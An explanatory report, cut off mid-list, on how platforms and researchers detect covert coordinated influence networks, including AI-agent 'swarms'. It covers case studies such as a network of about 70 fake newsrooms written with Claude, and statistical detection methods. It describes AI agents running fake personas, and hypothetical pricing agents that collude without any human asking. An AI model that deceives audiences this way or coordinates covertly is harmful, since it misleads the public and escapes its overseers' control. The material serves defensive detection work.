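# Detecting covert coordinated influence by AI agents in online and economic systems

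## What is covert coordinated influence, and what do AI agents change?

Covert coordinated influence is the use of several online accounts to pursue a shared goal while hiding the link between them from the people they are meant to influence. A government may run social media accounts for a few hundred invented citizens who praise it. A seller may review its own product under fifty names, and a trader may pass an asset back and forth between its own accounts to make it look popular. The audience believes that many people have independently reached the same view, and gives that view more weight than if it came from one source.

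Until recently, people did most of this work with help from simple scripts. AI agents can now take over much of it. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. For example, it can open a browser, read the replies to a post and decide what to write next. Platforms, marketplaces and market regulators developed many of their detection methods against human operators and crude automation. It is unclear how well those methods work when a capable agent runs each account.

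### Coordination, false identity and harm

Coordination, false identity and harm can occur separately, though public discussion tends to conflate them. Accounts are coordinated when they act toward a common goal. An account has a false identity when it misrepresents who is behind it. Harm is damage to someone, on the platform or off it. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) surveys 122 papers and concludes that authenticity and harmfulness are independent of each other. It also treats orchestration, the degree of planning behind a group's actions, as a separate property, which ranges from a network of bots run by one controller to a viral trend that nobody planned.

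Four simple cases show how the properties come apart.

| Case | Coordinated? | False identity? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan club promoting a singer's new song | Yes | No | Rarely |
| A paid troll farm, whose staff post under invented names | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A company with hundreds of labeled bots, such as one weather account per city | Yes | No | Rarely |
| One person with two hundred fake accounts | Yes, once the accounts act together | Yes | Depends on the use |

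Synchronized posting is not enough to identify manipulation. Members of a fan club may post the same hashtag within the same hour without having agreed on anything. Political campaigns coordinate their supporters' posts deliberately, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who called enlisting supporters in coordinated social media efforts "a routine campaign practice". Weather bots run by a single owner are more synchronized than any fan club, but they deceive nobody if each one displays the owner's name.

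If one person runs all two hundred fake accounts, it is unclear whether their activity counts as coordination. Mannocci and colleagues note that an analyst may model a group of users as one actor or as many, and that the choice affects the result. Influence depends on what the audience sees, which is two hundred people, so it makes sense to count the accounts rather than the humans behind them.

A false identity doesn't prove bad intent. Participants in the Arab Spring protests hid their identities to escape surveillance and reprisals, while some hate groups organize openly under their own names. Harm is even harder for outsiders to judge, because a boycott can look like abuse to its target and justified activism to its supporters.

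Covert coordinated influence requires coordination and a hidden link between the participants. It does not require harm or, strictly, fake names, since real people can conceal that someone is paying them all. Platforms often use different criteria. In June 2020, many teenagers used TikTok to organize a mass booking of places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, which they then did not attend. Each booking looked like a separate decision to the people counting them. The bookings inflated the expected turnout, and the rally had many empty seats. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against such a campaign under its main policy on coordinated deception, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users.

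### The terms, and where they come from

Sybil accounts are many accounts that look independent but have one controller. The name goes back to *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on computer networks by Douceur, a Microsoft researcher. An influence operation is an organized attempt to shift what a target audience believes or does, often with its origin concealed. It may use Sybil accounts, a fake research institute, paid commentators or a news site. At an online company, the trust-and-safety team deals with both. Its staff write the rules against abuse, fraud and manipulation and enforce them with automated systems and human reviewers. The phrase "trust and safety" comes from commerce. The auction site eBay was using it in 1999 for a program meant to make strangers willing to trade with each other.

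The present system of enforcement grew out of the case of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that ran accounts posing as politically active Americans around the 2016 US presidential election. A US grand jury indicted the company and others in February 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* alleges that the agency employed hundreds of people, with more than 80 assigned to its American project by July 2016, and that its operators set up hundreds of accounts using stolen or invented American identities. It also alleges that after the election they organized rallies for and against the president-elect in New York on the same day. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) in July 2018 while announcing further action against the agency. Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's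 head of cybersecurity policy, later listed the company's announcements of such cases, beginning with the removal of 32 Pages and accounts on July 31. By October 2019 the company had announced more than 50 takedowns within a year. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) states that Facebook bases these takedowns on the behavior it observes, not on who the actors are or what they say.

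Gleicher gave a practical reason for that principle. Most of what such campaigns post, he said, is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic accounts. Content also does not reliably show whether the account posting it is deceptive. Facebook's security staff have seen deceptive campaigns reuse genuine posts to build an audience, and real people share images without knowing that an influence operation made them.

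CIB remains a company's policy term, and the company has changed its definition several times. The 2018 version covered groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In 2019 Facebook added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. A later version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy no longer includes that condition. It defines CIB as a particularly sophisticated form of deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. A sophisticated network could therefore qualify whether it promotes a product or a candidate.

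Other companies use different terms and sometimes judge the same network differently. When a Chinese propaganda campaign known as Spamouflage attacked the Hong Kong democracy movement on several platforms, Google and Twitter each removed parts of it as an influence or information operation. Reddit recognized the material as low-quality and one-sided but did not consider it a violation of its rules.

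CIB is also much narrower than the problem of fake accounts. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook worldwide. In the second half of that year, it removed one CIB network that targeted countries in the European Economic Area. These figures cannot be used to calculate a ratio, because they cover different territories and one counts accounts while the other counts networks. Still, a team can remove huge numbers of fake accounts yet find very few influence operations.

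### From copied posts to AI swarms

Influence campaigns from the Internet Research Agency's era used fairly simple tactics. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) list synchronized posting, hashtag flooding, and rings of accounts that repost one another. These tactics make a view look popular to readers and to recommendation algorithms. The worry is that AI agents can make a view look just as popular without the repetition.

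The most cited description of that danger is a policy article in the journal *Science*. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm by five properties, and each departs from the copy-and-paste bot:

- **Lasting identity and memory.** A simple bot had a name and a picture but no past, and its operator could discard it after one burst of posting. A swarm account can recall an argument from last month and pick it up again.
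- **Shared objectives with varied tone and content.** Older networks pushed a message by repeating it. Members of a swarm can argue for one conclusion in many voices, for different reasons.
- **Adaptation in real time.** A script runs unchanged until somebody rewrites it. A swarm responds to engagement, to cues from the platform and to what people reply.
- **Minimal human oversight.** Staff used to schedule the posts and supply the text, which limited how many convincing accounts an operation could keep up.
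- **The ability to work across platforms.** A script written for one site is of little use on another, whereas an agent can carry a persona and its story from site to site.

Not all of this is new. The Internet Research Agency worked on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter at once, and some state-backed campaigns have lasted for years and changed their tactics. Those operations relied on paid staff for their persistence and flexibility. A swarm would combine both with a scale that previously required copying text. Schroeder and colleagues observe that detectors generally look for activity so similar across accounts that it is unlikely to be independent. Varied wording and irregular posting times remove part of that similarity, which can make a swarm harder to detect.

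The article's central forecast is what it calls synthetic consensus. A swarm plants a claim in many separate communities, adapts it to each community's language, and has its accounts like and repeat it. People adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so a claim that appears widely supported wins more believers. Besides spreading false beliefs, this makes collective judgment less reliable. The average of many people's judgments can be better than an expert's, but only if the judgments are independent, and a thousand accounts with one controller look like many independent judgments but add no information.

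It is uncertain how likely these harms are. Schroeder and colleagues call them conditional and expect them most where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They also report that only 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the Internet Research Agency's content in 2016, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as evidence of the limits of human labor, and argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed. AI could plausibly increase output this way, but more content does not guarantee a larger audience, and the 2016 campaign also failed to reach a wide audience.

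No one had documented a full swarm in actual use by the autumn of 2026. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from the lesser cases of AI-assisted writing and centrally managed networks of invented personas, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. People would supply local knowledge, judgment and access to platforms, while the models would supply translation, variety and volume. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor them, already reduce the time and cost of writing short political posts in a persona's voice, but their use in real coordinated campaigns remains untested.

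### Who is in control

The word "swarm" does not specify how much of the plan comes from a person. Three cases need to be distinguished because they leave different evidence and call for different responses.

A person may direct each account and use AI as a writing tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes combining AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts as typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that, in a campaign the company exposed in August 2026, operators in Russia had ChatGPT write comments in English and hide any linguistic clue that the writers were Russian. People still choose the targets and run the accounts in such operations, so investigators can still study their habits and mistakes.

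A person may instead set a goal and leave the rest to the agents. Orlando and colleagues simulated this arrangement with a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and the other forty played ordinary users. Nobody told the ten how to coordinate. At each step, an agent decided for itself whether to post, comment, re-share or follow, using its memory and the response to its earlier posts. An investigator who found a real network like this might recover the original instruction, but would find no human decision behind any particular post.

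Finally, agents may coordinate toward something that no person asked for. Suppose five shops each tell their own pricing agent to earn as much as possible. If the agents learn that undercutting one another lowers their profits, prices stay high even though no shopkeeper has proposed or approved an agreement. Existing rules fit this case poorly. Meta's policy on inauthentic behavior describes a network "controlled by the same individual or individuals", but these agents have no common controller. Attribution, which means identifying who is behind a network, also has no obvious answer here.

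A scale of autonomy only partly separates the three. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents a scale that runs from AI as a tool, where a person fully controls the task, to AI as an expert, which leads the work while a person gives guidance. This distinguishes a writing tool from an agent with its own goal to pursue, but it is little help in identifying unrequested coordination, which can occur even when people keep a close watch. Each of the five shopkeepers could approve every price change and still not notice that the agents had stopped competing.

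### Why ratings, prices and trading volume belong here

A shopper who sees 900 good reviews trusts them because 900 buyers seem to have judged separately. Similar prices at five shops suggest that competition has pushed prices close to costs. Investors take heavy trading in an asset as a sign that many people want to own it. Like a wave of posts on social media, these signals carry information only as long as the parties behind them are independent.

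Some computer networks guard against a dishonest member by spreading each task over several members. Douceur showed that this safeguard fails if several of those members are one party under different names. If the system can withstand a fraction φ of false identities and each attacker can hold *g* of them, the share of attackers it can withstand is only about φ/*g*. Product ratings have the same weakness. If 1,800 honest buyers each leave one rating and a single seller leaves 200, that seller is one participant in 1,801 but has left a tenth of the ratings. Douceur also showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, for instance that all participants have nearly equal resources and that everyone checks all identities at the same moment.

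Economic cases differ from political ones in where the deception lies. Fake reviewers need false identities, but colluding sellers can be real companies that trade under their own names and hide only the link between them. Some coordination in markets is genuine and open. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit openly urged one another to buy shares in the retailer GameStop, against hedge funds that had bet on the price falling. The price surged and the funds lost heavily. A detector that looked only for accounts buying the same share in the same week would have flagged those investors along with any manipulators.

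## How do trust-and-safety teams find and remove a network of fake accounts?

Investigators usually start with a few suspicious accounts. They search for others under the same control, check that the links between the accounts are not coincidences, and try to identify who runs them. An investigation can end with the removal of thousands of accounts. Investigators keep watching afterward because the operators often come back.

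### From a first lead to removal

Some leads come from automated systems that scan a platform for suspicious patterns, and others from investigators who already follow a particular region or group. Many of the rest come from outsiders. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes a Russian network built around an invented think tank, the "International Burke Institute", which Meta found after OpenAI shared information about it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it uncovered a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization.

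Ordinary users are a less dependable source of reports. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages (public profiles for brands and organizations) that used emotive AI-generated pictures to find victims for a gift-card fraud. People often took the pictures for junk, so they had no reason to report a scam.

Investigators then start from one known account, look for others that share something with it, such as a device, an email address or a web domain, and repeat the search from each account they find. Meta's fraud team also uses this method. A US center that fights fraud against older people gave the team a set of suspicious email addresses, which led to more than 2,000 accounts. In another case, a partner reported a few advertising accounts, which led the team to a network of over 10,000 accounts and other assets.

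The further investigators extend the search, the more likely they are to include uninvolved accounts. Two accounts may use the same internet address because their owners live in the same dormitory. A genuine community page may share a network's links because its administrator liked the posts. Investigators therefore want several connections between accounts, but a second connection adds little if it has the same innocent explanation as the first. For example, students in one dormitory may share an address and also have opened their accounts in the same week of term.

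Finding out who controls the accounts is a separate task, and teams often identify only some of the people involved. Meta traced one network of 1,263 Facebook and Instagram accounts and Pages to people in Israel, and believes they were working for several clients, whom it did not name. In another case, it found freelancers and thinks Russian individuals had hired them to hide the campaign's origin. In *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?*, Stamos (2018) discusses how hard it is to publicly tie suspicious activity to a particular organization. Companies also revise their conclusions. In December 2025, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) updated its attribution of a long-running Iranian operation to a group known as Endless Mayfly.

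Trust-and-safety teams can remove a network before they know who runs it. Once Meta is satisfied that a network is deceptive, it takes down the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved. Removing them all at once is better than removing them one at a time, which would warn the operators while they still had other accounts to use. Removal can also affect bystanders, because operators sometimes take over or infiltrate genuine communities. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* announced a rule change to help such communities stay online when they had no part in the deception.

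### The signals, and who can see them

Investigators draw on six families of signals. Much of the strongest evidence is visible only to the platform.

| Signals | What they can show | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: internet addresses, devices, registration details, ad payments | Which accounts have the same operator, and where that operator may be | Only the platform, for its own accounts; anyone can look up some details of a website's domain and hosting |
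| Account history: creation dates, dormant periods, changes of name | That someone prepared a batch of accounts in advance | Partly public; the platform has the full record |
| Behavior: when and how accounts post, comment, like and share | That accounts act together | Largely public, if an outsider can collect enough of it |
| Connections: follows, friendships, shared control of a Page | Which accounts support which | Follows are often public; the people running a Page usually are not |
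| Content: text, images, links, invented biographies | A common script, source or template | Public, except in private groups and messages |
| Outside tips | What the same operators do elsewhere | Whoever receives the tip |

Technical signals are the most direct. In the gift-card network, a few devices controlled a disproportionate number of accounts. The profiles seemed to belong to people in many countries, but Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. An outside researcher could not have seen the shared devices from the profiles.

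Payments are more ambiguous evidence. The operators behind the Burke Institute, which mainly targeted France, paid for advertisements in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The use of quetzales is odd enough to justify a closer look, but it does not show who paid. Other Russian networks paid mostly in dollars, as many honest advertisers do.

Skilled operators know that platforms collect this evidence, so they buy devices with no history of abuse and route their traffic through proxy servers to make it seem to come from elsewhere. Investigators then need other evidence. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Russian operators ran a small set of Facebook Pages posing as local media. They had created some of the Pages months earlier and posted ordinary news on them, then renamed the Pages all at once just before the campaign began. Each Page had a plausible past, but the simultaneous renaming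 suggested a common plan.

The timing of activity can also suggest that accounts are run from a workplace. In 2023 SecurityWeek reported on a Chinese network of fake accounts whose activity pattern, according to Meta, strongly suggested office staff with daily schedules. Posts sometimes contain more direct signs of organization. The gift-card operators put coded strings in theirs, which Meta believes they used to track the campaign, much as legitimate marketers do.

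Dormant accounts produce no behavior to analyze, but their registration details and names can still show that they are fake. Meta disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably so that they would look old and established by the time scammers used them. Their registrations differed from those of ordinary accounts in several ways. Software had also apparently assembled their names from Hindi characters without regard for the language, and some were impossible to pronounce. Names may become less useful as evidence because a language model could easily generate realistic ones, but it would be harder to make half a million registrations look unrelated.

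### Seventy newsrooms with one operator

The commercial network that Anthropic calls GTG-54002 left evidence in almost every one of these families. It included about 70 news sites, each presented as an independent local newsroom with its own reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, formerly Twitter, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the material and spread it. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for audiences on six continents.

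Anthropic came across the operation while investigating influence campaigns in the region around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The operators were using Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant. The evidence that the sites belonged together came from several places:

- **Publication times.** On September 11, 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The operators had adjusted the tone for different regions, and numerous X accounts circulated the links at the same time.
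- **Registration dates.** Someone in France had registered the sites' domains within a ten-week window in mid-2025.
- **Account creation.** Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025, the same period as the websites. Many had AI-generated profile photos.
- **Hosting.** All the sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, meaning one installation of web software with its own identifier. That identifier tied the roughly 70 sites to one operator's account.

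The shared deployment is much stronger evidence than the three-minute interval or the launch dates. Independent newspapers often publish the same news-agency report within minutes, and many unrelated sites launch in any given ten weeks. Separate newsrooms, however, have little reason to run their sites from one account. A web agency could host many clients that way, but its clients would not usually publish versions of the same story minutes apart or acquire their commenters in the same two months.

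The operators deceived readers by publishing under the bylines of journalists who did not exist. They also rewrote single stories with opposite ideological slants for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated regions without their original context. Common ownership alone would not prove deception, since a publishing company can legitimately own 70 local papers.

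Anthropic could also see the instructions given to Claude, which neither X nor a reader could. The instructions required a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, so that software could publish the results automatically. A later section discusses what such records can add to a platform's own evidence.

Anthropic attributed the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, but could not establish who had paid for the work. The network's political position changed from one country to another, as one would expect of a business with several customers. Anthropic saw signs that at least one customer had an interest in the Congo-Rwanda conflict, and found no evidence that any government directed the operation. Only 318 articles, less than 4 percent of the total, concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is weak evidence for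 such a customer. The early audience is more suggestive, because the great majority of the fake personas following the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to that country. The Congolese news page was also the most shared in the operation.

Anthropic banned the account and the organization behind it, but it had no power over the websites or the X accounts, so it shared the deployment identifier and the list of domains and accounts to let other companies act. Most of the articles had attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic placed the network in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far their material spreads, because the operators had used more than one platform but nothing suggested that their articles had spread beyond their own sites and accounts.

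### An Iranian network caught early on Instagram

A platform can watch a network develop, which Anthropic could not do. The March edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network of 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts, aimed mainly at Americans. Meta removed it in the last quarter of 2025. The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026) reports that Meta found the network by detecting coordinated behavior across the accounts and links to Iranian operations it already knew about.

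Meta analyzed the case with a "kill chain", a list of the steps an attacker must take, each of which gives defenders a chance to intervene. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed the version for online operations. Its ten phases run from acquiring assets to enabling longevity (SecurityWeek). Meta organizes its account of the Iranian network around four of them.

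The operators had been running dozens of fake American personas on X since 2024 and expanded to Meta's services in the summer of 2025. Meta notes that operators of this kind use clean devices and proxy or cloud addresses to hide their location. Its investigators still found signals that led to individuals in Iran, and they identified the wider network by combining technical indicators with behavior patterns the accounts shared.

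The operators then disguised the network by dividing their accounts into "creators" and "amplifiers". The creators had jobs, interests and life stories. They included an American political scientist with a doctorate, a women's rights activist and an Albanian cartoonist, and operators gave each of them several good AI-generated photos. The amplifiers were simpler accounts that liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts. This division saves the operators work because only a few personas need a convincing life. But an amplifier that does little except praise the same few strangers is easier to connect to them than a well-made persona would be on its own.

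In the engagement phase, the creators often reshared posts by real, prominent pro-Palestinian users, added captions and tagged the original authors. Meta thinks they hoped those users would repost them in return. The amplifiers then made the posts look popular. About 41,000 accounts followed one or more of the Instagram personas, but real users hardly engaged with them. Engagement is a better guide to influence than follower count, which can include fake accounts and people who never see a post.

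Meta says it caught this network in its infancy, which is fair for Instagram, but the wider operation had already been active on X for over a year. Each company sees only its own service, so a network it discovers early may belong to an operation that has long been active elsewhere.

The last phase, longevity, began after the removal. The operators quickly tried to return to Instagram, but they no longer built elaborate personas. Some new accounts mostly commented on protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. Others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive, probably in reserve. Automated systems caught some of the new accounts, and investigators removed the rest by hand. Other Iran-based operators, or perhaps the same ones, kept trying to reach Americans. In August 2026, Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported the removal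 of another 35 accounts, some posing as ordinary Americans.

### Why Meta judges behavior and not content

The Iranian network shows the practical problem with judging content. Its creators reposted what real activists had written, so a rule against those messages would have silenced the activists too. Similarly, a Russian campaign in the United States promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative. A fact-checker would have found nothing false in the articles, since the campaign deceived readers about who was promoting them and why.

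Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy therefore applies regardless of content or ideology, in line with the reasoning Gleicher gave in 2019. This also means Meta does not have to decide which side of a political dispute is right. Investigators still examine what accounts post, because a shared template or a story copied across 70 sites can help to prove that accounts belong together, even though the opinions in the story are not grounds for removal.

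Capable language models strengthen the case for behavioral detection because they can produce fluent, varied text for any persona. According to Meta's August report, behavioral detection still works against networks that use AI, but this claim needs separate examination.

Removing accounts because of shared devices and login patterns makes a company less accountable, since outsiders cannot check the evidence. If a company removes a post for its content, anyone who saved the post can dispute the decision. Meta gives approved researchers access to previously public material from removed networks and publishes technical indicators for other investigators, but neither lets a researcher reconstruct the full case. Publishing all the evidence would help honest critics, but it would also teach operators which mistakes to avoid.

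### What removal achieves

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, has continued despite years of removals. Meta attributes it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, and says that ANO Dialog, founded by Moscow's city government, has more recently played a growing role. The campaign became known for websites that imitate real news outlets. By late 2024, its activity on Meta's services had shifted to large numbers of crude advertisements, most of them an image with a short text and no link. The operators made no effort to build an audience. Meta reports that its automated systems typically block these advertisements before anyone sees them.

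In late January 2026 this daily activity suddenly stopped. It resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May the operators went back to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel, which had been one of their main targets.

While the operation paused on Meta's services, it continued elsewhere. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), published March 1, describes a network of websites that had operated continuously since 2022. A social media company can remove accounts and block links to such sites, but it cannot take the sites offline. Earlier monitoring by Qurium (2024) found that the operators used companies registered in the UK to keep setting up new internet providers inside large European data centers.

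The same organizations also started smaller campaigns that look quite different from the mass advertising. A Social Design Agency network of 21 accounts and Pages promoted invented news brands to audiences in the European Union and Ukraine. ANO Dialog ran a network aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election, using a local media brand and AI-generated personas who posed as members of the Armenian diaspora. Another of its campaigns, aimed at Moldova, Ukraine, the United States and several African countries, combined propaganda with opinion polls. The operators asked leading questions, then advertised the answers as if they were reliable statistics.

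Investigators could connect these campaigns to known operators because organizations keep some of their habits. The Social Design Agency network sent readers through chains of redirecting links and showed its pages only to visitors in chosen countries, as Doppelganger had done in 2023 and 2024. One ANO Dialog network had hired the same contractor as Doppelganger. The main reason to document a network thoroughly before deleting it is that investigators can use the record to recognize its successor. Anthropic also uses past behavior to recognize people it has banned. It built detection around the behavior of one operator in Bangladesh, who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, because it expected further attempts.

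Meta concludes that disruption displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them", but argues that steady pressure still raises operators' costs and lowers the quality of their work. The returning Iranian accounts support this, since they were cruder than the personas they replaced. Doppelganger's main campaign also became cruder, but its offshoots moved toward invented media brands and more developed personas, and some gained followers. About 9,600 accounts followed the Armenian network's Pages, and about 10,400 followed its Instagram accounts. Blocking the cheap advertisements may have pushed the organizations toward methods that cost more per account and are harder to spot.

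## How is coordination measured from what accounts do and whom they know?

Outside researchers rarely have a platform's technical evidence, but they can often see what accounts share, when they share it and whom they follow. They can use these records to estimate how unlikely two accounts are to be acting independently. Ordinary people also share popular posts, often at the same hours of the day, so a detector has to distinguish suspicious similarity from similarity due to popularity and habit.

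### From shared posts to clusters of accounts

Many detectors follow a procedure that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out in general form. It needs no examples of known fake accounts. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Choose a behavioral trace, such as reposts, links, hashtags, images or posting times, and leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
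2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item. Each cell holds the number of times the account shared the item.
3. Reduce the weight of popular items.
4. Compute how similar each pair of rows is.
5. Draw a coordination network, in which the accounts are nodes and the similarities are links, and keep only the strongest links.
6. Extract clusters. The simplest kind is a connected component, a group in which a chain of links joins every account to every other.

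The usual weight in step 3 comes from text search, where it goes by the name of inverse document frequency. If *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared an item, the item's weight is

*w* = ln(*N*/*n*)

A post that everybody shared has a weight of zero, and a post with two sharers has a high one. The analyst multiplies each count by the item's weight, which turns each account into a list of numbers. Cosine similarity then compares two such lists, *a* and *b*:

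*s* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …))

Only items that both accounts shared add to the numerator, and the denominator corrects for how much each account shares. The result ranges from 0, for accounts with no items in common, to 1, for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accounts, half shared a viral post. Account A shared it and two obscure posts that only account B also shared. Account C shared the viral post and a minor one with ten sharers.

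| Item | Sharers | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral post | 500 | 0.693 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obscure post 1 | 2 | 6.215 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obscure post 2 | 2 | 6.215 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minor post | 10 | 4.605 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without weights, the similarity of A and C is 1/(√3 × √2), or 0.41. With weights, the top of the fraction is 0.693², or 0.48, and the bottom is 8.82 × 4.66, or about 41, so the similarity falls to about 0.012. The similarity of A and B rises from 0.82 to 0.997, because nobody else shared the two posts they have in common, and those posts now count far more than the one that half the population shared.

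Pacheco and colleagues applied the procedure to five sets of Twitter data. For the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they compared images by color, so that slightly altered copies would still match, and kept the strongest 1 percent of links. That left three main clusters with 315 accounts, one supporting the protesters and two opposing them. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they looked for accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day, reasoning that a paraphrased message would probably keep its hashtags. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, which posted through an app called "Backfire Trump" that tweeted at the president about gun deaths. Those accounts were certainly coordinated, but their owners may simply have signed up for the app.

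In two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check for automation, most of the coordinated accounts looked human. A detector that checked each account separately for bot-like behavior would have missed them.

The cutoff in step 5 is the procedure's weak point, because keeping the strongest 1 percent of links leaves some links in any dataset, even if nobody coordinates. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested such cutoffs on 49 million tweets by campaign accounts from six countries and by genuine users who discussed the same topics. One of their measures was the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. With the cutoffs used in earlier research, the average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the trace. Tuning the cutoffs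 to the known answers raised the averages only to between 0.52 and 0.72.

Luceri and colleagues got better results when they ranked accounts by their position in the network instead of by the strength of individual links. Their measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for an account linked to many well-connected accounts. Campaign accounts tend to resemble many others in the campaign, whereas two friends with the same hobby may closely resemble only each other.

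### How much similarity would chance produce?

In a large set of accounts, many posts coincide by chance. Suppose two accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. They form 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of posts. The posts in each pair fall within ten seconds of each other with a probability of 20/86,400, since either may come first and a day has 86,400 seconds. The two accounts will therefore post within ten seconds of each other about 0.023 times a day on average, or once in six weeks. But 10,000 such accounts form almost 50 million pairs of accounts, which together produce more than a million coincidences a day.

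Requiring pairs of accounts to coincide repeatedly removes most chance matches. On an average day, about 13,000 pairs would coincide at least twice by chance, about 100 at least three times, and fewer than one at least four times. Real people produce more coincidences because they do not post at random times. If all 10,000 accounts posted only during the same 12 hours, about nine pairs a day would reach four coincidences.

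Analysts usually also require both accounts to act on the same item, and then decide how close in time the two actions must be. Researchers have used anything from one second to several weeks. In *A Synchronized Action Framework for Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2022) chose five minutes and pointed out a flaw in the common practice of dividing the day into fixed windows. If one account tweets a hashtag at 1:04 and another at 1:06, the tweets are only two minutes apart but fall into different five-minute windows. When posts are evenly spread, this method misses half of the matches. Magelinski and colleagues instead grouped the tweets by hashtag and moved a sliding window along each group, which finds every match without comparing every tweet with every other.

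Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, varied the time window from ten seconds to a day on data from 14 campaigns. Short windows picked out accounts that reposted almost simultaneously but missed slower groups, while long windows could also link strangers who had come across the same popular post. Making the windows overlap hardly changed precision (the share of flagged accounts that are truly coordinated) or recall (the share of truly coordinated accounts that the method flags). This is surprising if fixed windows lose half the matches, but campaign accounts probably repost together so often that the remaining matches still connect them.

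A null model makes the comparison with chance more rigorous by estimating how similar two accounts would look if they acted independently. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, start from a list with one line for each time an account shared an item. Shuffling the items while leaving the accounts in place keeps each account as active and each item as popular as before, but removes any agreement about what to share. Statisticians call this a permutation test. Shuffling the full list repeatedly would take too much computing, so Silva and colleagues approximate it by drawing random items from the list.

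For each pair they draw *B* = 100,000 random similarities and count how many are at least as high as the real one. If that number is *r*, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *r*)/(1 + *B*)

A low p-value means that independent accounts would rarely look so similar. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed similarity cutoff would have treated them alike. But the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active one, because accounts that share hundreds of items overlap heavily by chance.

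Even a very low p-value is weak evidence when there are millions of pairs. With 100,000 draws, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.00001, and about 500 of the 50 million pairs in the earlier example would reach it by chance. Silva and colleagues do not correct for this, so their scores can help investigators decide which accounts to examine first but do not give the probability that an account is fake. Their null model also does not account for time or topic. Two strangers who follow the same football club will share many of the same obscure posts, and the model will assign that overlap a low p-value.

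### What should count as chance?

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, by Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), shows how much depends on what the null model attributes to chance. It takes as given which items each account acted on and asks only whether the timing is suspicious. The authors tried four ways of randomizing the times:

- Spread the actions evenly over the whole period of the data.
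- Spread each account's actions evenly over the period in which that account was active.
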